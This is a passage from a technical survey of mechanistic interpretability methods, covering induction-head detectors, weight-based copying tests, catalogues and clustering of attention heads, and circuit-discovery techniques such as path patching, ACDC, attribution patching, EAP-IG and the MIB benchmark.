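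If $n = 50$, the two copies fill positions 1 to 100. The token at position 70 is the same as the one at position 20, so an induction head at position 70 should attend to position 21, which holds the token that came next the first time. The program therefore reads $A_{70,21}$. It does the same for every position from 51 to 100 and averages the 50 numbers. A perfect induction head scores 1, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all positions so far scores about 0.014, and a pure previous-token head scores 0.

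A head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token, at position 20, also scores 0. An off-by-one error in the code would therefore pick out a different kind of head, and the error is easy to make. Olsson and colleagues' appendix describes the target as earlier tokens "followed by" a match for the present token, which taken literally is position 19. Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* describes the target more clearly as "the token after the previous copy of the current token".

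Random tokens prevent the model from using word pairs it has memorised. On ordinary text, a head could attend from "Barack" to an earlier "Obama" because the two often go together, without looking for an earlier "Barack". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and a random sequence of 50 tokens contains only 49 of them, so it will hardly ever include a pair the model has learned. When the sequence is repeated, the model can therefore predict the second copy only from the first.

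Random tokens don't rule out every shortcut. With $n = 50$, a head that always attends 49 positions back would get a perfect score without matching anything. Rerunning the scan with a different $n$ exposes such a head.

Published versions of the detector differ in ways that affect its scores. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 random tokens four times, leave out the most and least common tokens, and average over 10 sequences. With four copies, a token in the last copy has three correct targets. A perfect head can score 1 if the program adds up the attention to all three, but no head can score above 0.5 if the program averages over the individual targets. Saanum and Schulz (2025) found in *Not all induction heads are created equal* that heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B also differ in how they choose among several targets. The version with a single repeat avoids both complications but can't reveal those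 differences between heads.

The induction score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to, which they measure with a separate copying score. They convert the head's output into logits, keep only the increases, and calculate the attended token's share of the total. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) drops this second test, on the grounds that many irrelevant heads also copy, whereas a high attention score is specific to induction heads. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the 1,024 heads had induction scores of 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98.

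The cutoff of 0.3 is a choice, since Olsson and colleagues describe the scores as a continuum, with a sharper division in small models than in large ones. A scan of a thousand heads will also produce some high scores by chance.

For the final step, Olsson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ablation. A full ablation sets the head's output to zero and lets everything downstream change. A pattern-preserving ablation first records all attention patterns, then removes the head's output while making later heads use the recorded patterns. This second kind can make an essential previous-token head look unimportant, because previous-token heads contribute to induction by changing where a later head attends, and the ablation leaves that contribution in place.

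### Testing for copying from the weights alone

A detector can also work without running any text. The copying test in Olah's lecture looks for positive eigenvalues in each head's table of logit changes, $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$. Here $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ turns vectors into logits. Researchers usually condense the eigenvalues into one number:

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

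The score is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive, and it is close to 0 for a random matrix. The numerator equals the sum of the diagonal entries of $M$, which is the total amount by which tokens raise their own logits.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, $M$ has 2.5 billion entries, but its eigenvalues can be computed without writing it out. The nonzero ones are the same as those of $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is only 64 by 64 in a model with GPT-2 small's head size. Reordering the matrices this way can change the composition measure, but it doesn't change the nonzero eigenvalues. Using this eigenvalue test, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

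The test can be wrong about individual tokens. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "cat" and "dog", and

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the head gets a perfect copying score. But the second column means that attending to "dog" raises "cat" by 3 and lowers "dog" by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, not proof. They also found copying hard to define, because some heads in slightly larger models copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, and it is unclear whether that should count.

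Olsson and colleagues build a similar weight-based test for the matching half of induction. They score every earlier head for previous-token attention, use those scores to weight the connections from the earlier heads into the later head's keys, and sum the eigenvalues of the result. In small attention-only models, both weight-based tests agree well with the scores from random sequences. The mathematics is much more complicated in large models with MLP layers, so the paper defines induction heads by their behaviour.

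### Inferring other roles from a head's parameters

Copying is only one of the relations that $M$ can contain. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, test for many others with a method they call MAPS. For each relation $R$ they collect a set $D_R$ of token pairs, such as France and Paris for "country to capital". The head's score is the share of pairs for which the second token is among the $k$ tokens that the head promotes most when it attends to the first:

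$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbf{1}\big[\,t \text{ is among the top } k \text{ entries in column } s \text{ of } M\,\big]$$

For most relations and models, they set $k = 10$ and count a head as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15%. They chose that threshold partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. It is well above chance, since a random ranking of 50,000 tokens would put the right one in the top ten only once in 5,000 attempts, but it still allows a head to fail on 85% of the pairs.

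Elhelo and Geva scored attention heads on 20 relations in six models with up to 70 billion parameters, then checked the scores against what the heads do on real prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was above 0.7 for most relations, but it was lower for a few, such as 0.46 for "product by company". For "word to last letter", the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 once the head could attend to the rest of the prompt.

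The ablation results are stronger evidence. Pythia 12B named the right capital 97% of the time. Its accuracy fell to zero after Elhelo and Geva removed the highest-scoring capital heads, but only to 95% when they removed equally many random heads. Accuracy on unrelated control tasks hardly changed. The effect was less specific for other relations. For example, removing the heads for comparatives ("big" to "bigger") cut accuracy from 91% to 20%, but it also lowered accuracy on the control tasks from 92% to 63%. Each experiment could remove up to 150 heads, so these results support the list as a whole more than any single head on it.

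MAPS also identified 25 heads in GPT-2 small and 46 in GPT-2 medium that perform operations similar to those in published circuits but that earlier studies had not listed. Some may never matter in practice, because $M$ describes what a head would write if it attended to a given token, not whether it ever attends to that token. For the same reason, MAPS can't distinguish an induction head from any other head that copies, and it can't detect a previous-token head, whose role depends on position. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge that the method ignores the query-key matrix and can express only relations between vocabulary tokens. They also found fewer recognisable heads in early layers, where representations may not yet correspond to output tokens.

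A mechanism with several heads also depends on the connections between them. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, propose an alternative to Elhage and colleagues' composition measure. Each head in GPT-2 small writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and a later head forms its keys from another such subspace. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the projection kernel is

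$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U^{\top}U'\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the subspaces. The value runs from 0 to 64 and roughly counts shared dimensions. Two random subspaces of this size would average about 5.3. The older composition measure gives extra weight to directions in which a head's matrices are large, while the projection kernel treats all directions equally.

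In a two-layer model, the projection kernel was high for exactly two pairs of heads, which linked the two strongest previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The older measure was high for only one of these pairs and was noisier elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, the projection kernel was again high between previous-token heads and induction heads, and also between one head in the middle of the model and many later heads.

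Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures agree closely, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of that fall is a selection effect, since the group includes pairs that only one measure ranks highly. But researchers look mainly at the top-ranked pairs, so the choice of measure still largely determines which pairs they examine. The projection kernel may also miss a connection in which one head passes a strong signal to another along a single direction, because it counts that direction as only one dimension out of 64.

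### Catalogues of heads

Researchers scanned attention heads before anyone had described induction heads. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) scored all 144 heads of BERT, a Google language model that reads text in both directions, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one.

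They also built detectors for grammatical relations. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction, and compared the predictions with sentences that linguists had annotated. Their baseline always predicted the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation.

| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
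| Determiner to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Particle to its verb ("give *up*") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |

The head for direct objects is a better discovery than the head for particles, even though the particle head has the highest accuracy. Particles almost always come right after their verb, so a head that attended to the previous word would also score over 90%. Without the baseline, the noun modifier result would have looked like a success too.

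A head can score highly for a pattern that has little effect on the model's output. In the same scan, more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to a marker that separates passages. A detector for this pattern would have given many heads in these layers high scores. But Clark and colleagues estimated how much the output would respond to a small change in this attention and found very little effect. They concluded that heads probably attend to the marker when their usual function does not apply.

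Nanda's mosaic applies the induction detector to about 40 open models and shows where the heads are in each, with one heatmap per model and one cell per head. In Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer, while in their models with 24 and 40 layers, most are in the first half. Tom Lieberum replicated the work on public models and found candidate induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo mostly from the middle layers onwards. A scan limited to one depth would therefore miss many of them. Previous-token heads also appear in many models, but this doesn't establish whether they form in the same way in every training run.

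The detector also works on speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applied it to SpiritLM, a model that handles text and speech tokens, using random sequences of text, speech or a mixture. The pattern of high-scoring heads was similar in all three cases, but the scores varied in strength, so a fixed cutoff could select different heads for each type of input.

### What a detector misses

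A detector finds only what its author has defined. The induction score, for example, gives no credit for looser kinds of matching.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows that an induction score misses looser kinds of matching. The paper presents an Anthropic tool that plots every head in a model by a chosen score and lets researchers browse its attention patterns on real text. In Claude Haiku 3.5, early induction heads often copy literally, but heads in the middle layers match more loosely. In a poem, one of these middle-layer heads attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The two words rhyme, so the model can use the earlier line ending to predict that this line ends too. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The rhyming head turned up because it also performs some literal induction.

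*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that copy whole words or names instead of single tokens. Unlike ordinary induction heads, which attend to the next token, these heads attend to the last token of a multi-token word, where the model is more likely to store the meaning of the whole word. Finding them required a separate score that measures how much each head affects the copying of such words, so the researchers had to suspect that word-level copying existed before they designed the scan.

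### Clustering patterns without labels

One way around this limit is to have a program group similar heads or attention patterns before anyone interprets them. In 2019, Clark and colleagues measured how differently each pair of heads distributes its attention over the same text, then plotted the heads so that similar ones lay close together. The heads formed several clear clusters, which often matched behaviours the researchers had already identified, and heads in the same layer tended to be close. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) automated the grouping.

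The largest recent attempt is by Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They studied three StarCoder2 models, which write computer code and have 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, and treated each attention pattern as a 256-by-256 image:

1. They trained an image model to fill in attention patterns after hiding half of each one. Training used 72 million patterns and took less than 100 GPU hours.
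2. They chose 11 tasks, including completing a variable name in Java code, predicting the end of a line and, as a control, reading random tokens. Each task had 10,000 inputs.
3. The image model turned every pattern into a list of 512 numbers.
4. For each head separately, a program compressed these lists to 8 numbers and clustered about 110,000 patterns. The largest model has 1,920 heads, so it needed 1,920 separate clusterings.

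The clusters included the familiar diagonal and vertical stripes, as well as square patterns that Katzy and colleagues had not seen in earlier work. The squares disappeared when the input was random tokens, which suggests they reflect something in the code.

A classifier also used the clusters to predict whether the model's completion was correct. Its accuracy was 55% to 70%, depending on the task, where guessing would give 50%. Katzy and colleagues then removed the heads that mattered most to the classifier. On the task that improved most, removing a few heads gave 271 more correct answers in 2,000 attempts. Removing too many made every answer wrong. In the smallest model, this happened on the same task after they had removed 200 to 400 of its 720 heads, depending on which they removed first.

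This method found a pattern that nobody had defined, so clustering partly overcomes the limit. But Katzy and colleagues say that it identifies patterns without explaining them, and it doesn't show what the square patterns are for. The clusters also depend on what the program treats as similar. Large and small squares ended up in different clusters, although a person would probably group them together. Attention patterns don't show what a head copies, so two heads with the same pattern but different functions would look alike.

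Names for clusters also need care. Katzy and colleagues compare one diagonal pattern to an induction head, but a very similar diagonal appeared when the input was random tokens not arranged to repeat, which would give an induction head almost nothing to match. The diagonal may instead reflect attention to nearby positions. Testing with the induction detector's repeated random sequence would help settle this, so a precisely defined detector remains useful after clustering.

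A language model can describe patterns that researchers have not defined in advance. In a second part of their study, Elhelo and Geva find the 30 tokens that each head's output-value matrix amplifies most. For each of these tokens, they list the five tokens that the head promotes most, and they ask GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of the 2,224 heads in two models, including a head that moves from a period of time to the next longer one, such as "day" to "month". GPT-4o agreed with human judgements about whether a pattern existed in 80% of cases. This method reduces the labour considerably, but it is still limited to relations between single tokens.

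People still have to choose the inputs, decide what counts as similar, and turn a cluster into a testable claim. The last step can take a lot of work, as Luger and colleagues' study of a head that attends between places and people shows. The head's attention patterns on ordinary text were confusing. It attended from the basketball team "Knicks" to the player "Kidd", but not from "Nets", the team Kidd is best known for, so the researchers suspected that the head attends to the item that doesn't belong. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as "all cities in" some country when one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. On ordinary text, many of the head's attention patterns still did not clearly fit the rule, and the researchers think they have found only part of what it does.

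## Tracing a chosen behaviour to the parts that produce it

A scan needs a description of the mechanism before it can start. Tracing needs only a behaviour. The researcher picks something the model does, then replaces its parts until only those that the behaviour depends on are left. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* systematised a procedure that earlier studies had already followed. Spelled out, it has six steps:

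1. Choose a behaviour that the model shows reliably.
2. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in what the behaviour depends on.
3. Choose a metric that measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour.
4. Choose the units, such as heads or the connections between them, and patch in their values from the contrasting prompt.
5. Keep the units whose replacement changes the metric, and discard the rest.
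6. Work out what each remaining unit does.

Researchers usually go through the steps several times, with different prompts or finer units.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

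The contrasting prompts used the same templates with three different names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". No name appears twice, so the first two are equally good answers. Because the grammar is the same in both sets, patching between them leaves grammatical information unchanged.

Simple patching can't show whether a head acts on the output itself or through later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. To test whether a head acts directly on the logits:

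1. Run both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with this one head's output replaced by its saved value from the contrasting prompt. Hold all other heads at their values from the original prompt, so that none of them can react.
3. Measure the change in the logit difference.

A variant tests whether one head affects a later one by sending the changed signal only to the later head's query, key or value. Everything after that head runs normally.

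Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Patching the direct path to the logits caused a large drop for three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they called name movers. At the end of the sentence, these heads put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". To check that the heads copy names in general, they passed many names through each head's output-value matrix. Each name mover ranked the input name among its top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

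The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched these four heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The four heads attend mostly to the second "John", so the researchers patched the paths into these heads' values. They found heads that detect the repeated name, two of which were induction heads.

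| Class | Attends from | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Word after the first "John" | First "John" | Record which word came before |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Word after the first "John" | Mark "John" as repeated, and where |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | The same, without the detour |
| S-inhibition heads | End of the sentence | Second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
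| Name movers | End of the sentence | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | End of the sentence | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | End of the sentence | Varies | Take over if the name movers fail |

The induction heads have a use here that their definition does not suggest. They mostly pass on the position of the earlier "John", and the model uses this position as a pointer to avoid a name instead of to predict the next word. A scan would have found the same heads but not this use.

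The full circuit has 26 heads. Wang and colleagues tested it by replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name prompts. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues did not expect the last two classes in the table. To check that they had found all the name movers, they removed all three at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They classed the eight strongest of these heads as backups. In the intact model, half of the backups behave much like name movers, and the others do various things. The researchers suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, but they did not test this. Such backups are a problem for every method that tests parts one at a time.

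The two negative name movers reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that this limits the model's loss when it makes a mistake. Later work on copy suppression explained one of the two heads in much more detail.

The account also has a large gap, because the circuit contains only attention heads and the tests left all MLP layers intact. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. The 87% therefore applies to heads working with a complete set of unexplained MLP layers. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether the two would still agree. They usually did, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the whole effect.

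The circuit did support a prediction. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small rank the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John.

### What each choice changes

The IOI study depended on several seemingly minor decisions, such as which prompts to use when averaging each head's output. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over the IOI prompts themselves, the averages would have kept the information that some name occurs twice, because every IOI prompt contains a repeated name. The heads that detect this repetition would then have seemed unnecessary.

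Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB* that the contrasting prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the search finds the parts that distinguish the right name from a random name. This is a different and probably easier problem than distinguishing the right name from the other name in the sentence.

The measured effect of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a head writes the value 6 on the original prompt and 4 on the contrasting one, and averages 5 over many prompts. Zero ablation changes its output by 6, mean ablation by 1, and resampled ablation, which uses the value from the contrasting run, by 2. Most of the 6 is a constant unrelated to the difference between the prompts. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps for this reason. But on two small transformers compiled from known programs, the automated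 search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* recovered the exact circuit with zeros and did poorly with contrasting values.

The metric determines whether the search can find negative heads. Removing a negative name mover increases the logit difference, so a search that preserves a high logit difference will discard the head. The alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's whole output distribution is from the model's. Even with KL divergence, the automated search recovered the negative heads only at very strict settings. On another task, completing the documentation of a Python function, a task-specific metric worked better than KL divergence.

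The units can be heads or the connections between components. A search over connections can keep one use of a head's output without keeping the others, but it has many more units to test. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, and about 32,000 connections if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately.

### Removing connections one at a time

Nobody can test 32,000 connections by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* introduced an algorithm called ACDC that does the patching automatically:

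```
H = all connections in the model
run the contrasting prompts and save every value
for each node v, from the output back to the input:
    for each connection in H from an earlier node w to v:
        remove it: feed v the saved value of w instead
        measure the KL divergence from the full model
        if it rose by less than the threshold τ:
            leave the connection out for good
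        else:
            put it back
return H
```

A low threshold gives a large circuit that closely matches the model, and raising it makes the circuit smaller but less accurate. Once the search has cut all of a node's outgoing connections, that node can no longer affect the output, so the search eliminates whole regions of the model early.

The best-known result is for the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The contrasting prompts use a start year ending in "01", so almost any two-digit continuation is valid. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections. An earlier manual study had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in that study's circuit.

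This shows that the algorithm can reproduce a careful manual analysis. It is weaker evidence that the circuit is complete, because the manual analysis was the standard of comparison. The paper acknowledges that manual analyses used this way probably include unnecessary connections and miss important ones. The manual IOI circuit has 1,041 connections, and people are unlikely to have got every one right.

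ACDC is also greedy, so the order in which it tests connections affects the result, as the researchers saw in one of their experiments. If two connections do the same job, the algorithm can remove whichever it tests first, but then has to keep the other. Each test needs its own run of the model, so the method becomes slow as models grow.

### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by estimating what each patch would do. Let $M(a)$ be the metric as a function of one component's value $a$, with everything else about the prompt fixed. Patching replaces $a$ with $a'$, the value from the contrasting run, and changes the metric by $M(a') - M(a)$. If $M$ is roughly a straight line between the two values, its slope at $a$ is enough to predict the change:

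$$M(a') - M(a) \;\approx\; (a' - a)\cdot \nabla M(a)$$

One run on each prompt gives $a$ and $a'$ for every component. A single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every component. The number of passes through the model therefore no longer depends on the number of components.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to connections and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). The input to a component $v$ is a sum of earlier outputs. Patching the connection from $u$ to $v$ therefore shifts that input by $x'_u - x_u$, the difference in $u$'s output between the two runs, and the estimated effect is

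$$(x'_u - x_u)\cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}$$

Averaged over their tasks, this recovered known circuits better than ACDC did, with two forward passes and one backward pass.

For example, suppose the metric rises by 2 for each unit of $a$ until $a$ reaches 2.5, then stays flat, so $M(a) = 2\min(a, 2.5)$. If $a = 2$ and $a' = 1$, the slope is 2 and the estimate is $(1-2)\times 2 = -2$. This matches the true change, since $M$ falls from 4 to 2.

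Now take $a = 5$ and $a' = 0$. The true change is $-5$, but the slope at 5 is zero, so the estimate is zero. The component is saturated, so a small change in it has no effect, although removing it would have a large one. For the same reason, gradients can miss the match that an induction head makes.

Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the slope at several points between the two values:

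$$(a' - a)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla M\!\left(a' + \tfrac{k}{m}(a - a')\right)$$

With $m = 5$, the points are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The slopes there are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.8, so the estimate is $-5 \times 0.8 = -4$. This is not exact, but the component no longer looks useless. With more points the estimate approaches $-5$, and with one point the method is ordinary attribution patching.

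*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combined integrated gradients with EAP to make EAP-IG. It used five steps to be safe, though three would have been enough on the tasks it tested. Other uses of integrated gradients typically need 20 to 300. The method finds circuits that reproduce the behaviour well even though its estimates of individual patches' effects are inaccurate. Rough estimates can be enough because choosing a circuit mainly requires ranking the important connections near the top.

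Approximate scores can also misrank a component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) shows that attribution patching can miss important components because of saturation or cancellation. In cancellation, a component's large positive and negative effects nearly add up to zero, so a small error in either can hide what remains. The paper corrects for both problems and gives a way to bound the probability that important components are still missing.

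Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the size of the error. Write $\delta = a' - a$, $\hat\Delta$ for the first-order estimate, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. The largest part of the error is usually the next term in the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$. It depends on how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and the curvature of the patched component itself hardly predicts it. The term costs about one extra backward pass to compute. Zhang and Wang add it to the estimate as a correction, and also use it to flag unreliable scores:

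$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Exact patching ranked one head in the IOI circuit as the 7th most important in GPT-2 small, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The head's $\tilde R$ was 1.32, above the suggested warning level of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

The next table gives the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step version splits the patch into smaller steps and corrects each one.

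| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

The one-step correction made the estimates much worse in Pythia-410M, where the patch was too large for a second-order estimate. It would not help in the saturated example above either, because the curvature at $a = 5$ is also zero. On factual recall, every method's estimates were still very inaccurate. Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients on the 8-billion-parameter model because it would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task. But by their count, the five-step correction needs as many backward passes per head as integrated gradients, so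 its advantage on a model that large is hard to judge.

### Learned masks and searches for a variable

The methods so far score connections separately, whereas learning a mask selects the whole set at once. Each connection gets a number between 0 and 1, which blends its original value with a replacement, usually the one from the contrasting run. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to keep the model's output the same while pushing as many as possible to zero. At the end, the program rounds each number to 0 or 1 to discard or keep the connection.

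*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) scaled this approach to CodeLlama-13B using 32 H100 GPUs. EAP is faster when there are few prompts. The larger difficulty is that a person then has to interpret the circuits, which in large models can still have hundreds of connections after very heavy pruning.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm and looks for the place where the model stores one of its variables. Take the sum 17 + 25. A person adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1. If the model also stores a carry, then replacing it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. No single neuron need hold this value, so DAS looks for a set of directions in the model's internal vector. If the rows of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $h$ is the vector from the first sum and $h'$ the one from the second, the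 intervention is

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + R^{\top}R\,(h' - h)$$

This swaps only the part of the vector along the chosen directions. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the swaps produce the answers the hypothesis predicts.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search as a replacement for brute-force search. In one experiment, the method found a representation that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word's meaning entails another's. Closer study showed that this representation could be broken down into representations of the two words' identities. A perfect match therefore does not guarantee that the model has the variable in the simple form the researcher imagined.

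In the original method, the researcher also chooses how many directions to use. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presented Boundless DAS, which learns that number as well, and applied it to Alpaca, a chat model with billions of parameters. Alpaca solved a simple numerical reasoning problem with an algorithm that people can understand, and the algorithm still matched the model's internal workings when the researchers changed the inputs and instructions.

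### Comparing the methods on a benchmark

Until 2025, most papers tested their methods on their own tasks with their own metrics. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to fix the prompts, contrasting prompts and scoring. It covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, in four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. For circuits, the basic score is faithfulness:

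$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the whole model, and $\varnothing$ the model with everything patched. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model.

Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and the benchmark plots faithfulness against size. The area under this curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), and the area between the curve and 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD). If every circuit produced twice the model's logit difference, CPR would be 2, an excellent score, but CMD would be 1, a very bad one. CPR is suited to finding parts that help the model, while CMD is better for explaining what the model does, including the effects of parts that hurt its performance.

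*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the benchmark in which three teams submitted eight circuit methods. The last two rows of the table come from it. The scores are CMD, so lower is better.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
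| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG with unstable connections removed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG performs best overall. Exact patching should be the standard that the other methods approximate. It came close to perfect on GPT-2 small but did surprisingly badly on Qwen. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts, since it is so slow. It also tests connections one at a time, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing many together.

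Circuits made of whole components score badly partly because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing connections when a circuit includes it, so these circuits can't be small. Scores also depend on the replacement values used to find the circuit. On GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 with contrasting values and 0.29 with averages (lower is better). The benchmark evaluates every circuit with contrasting values, which favours circuits found in the same way.

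The best competition entries refined existing methods. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another found that some connections help in one sample of prompts and hurt in the next, so it kept only those whose effect had a consistent sign. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, because the ranking changes with the metric. By late 2026 the benchmark had become standard. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, uses it to test another replacement for integrated gradients.

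MIB has a separate track for variables such as the carry in addition, where DAS was the strongest of the original methods. In Llama-3.1 8B, swapping the variable that represents the chosen answer in the multiple-choice task gave the predicted output 94% of the time, averaged over layers. Swapping the carry did so only 54% of the time on average, and 65% in the best layer. The lower score could mean either that the model does not carry the one as people do or that the search failed to find where it does.

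The competition entries raised some DAS scores by adding non-linear transformations. In Llama, accuracy for the variable representing a city's country rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough transformation can find almost any variable, including one the model does not have.

### Tools and results from 2026

In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) put thirteen search algorithms into one software library. They have tested six of these algorithms on several families of models. They ran the six on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared each method's 15 top-ranked components with the 15 heads they took as the standard circuit.

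| Method | Score with contrasting values | Score with zeros | Known heads found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% | 25 |

EAP-GP averages gradients along a path that adapts to the model. IBCircuit learns a mask, and CD-T splits every internal value into a relevant and an irrelevant part; neither needs contrasting prompts. ACDC's low scores are probably weak evidence about the algorithm, since Seth and colleagues had to force its connections into a fixed number of components.

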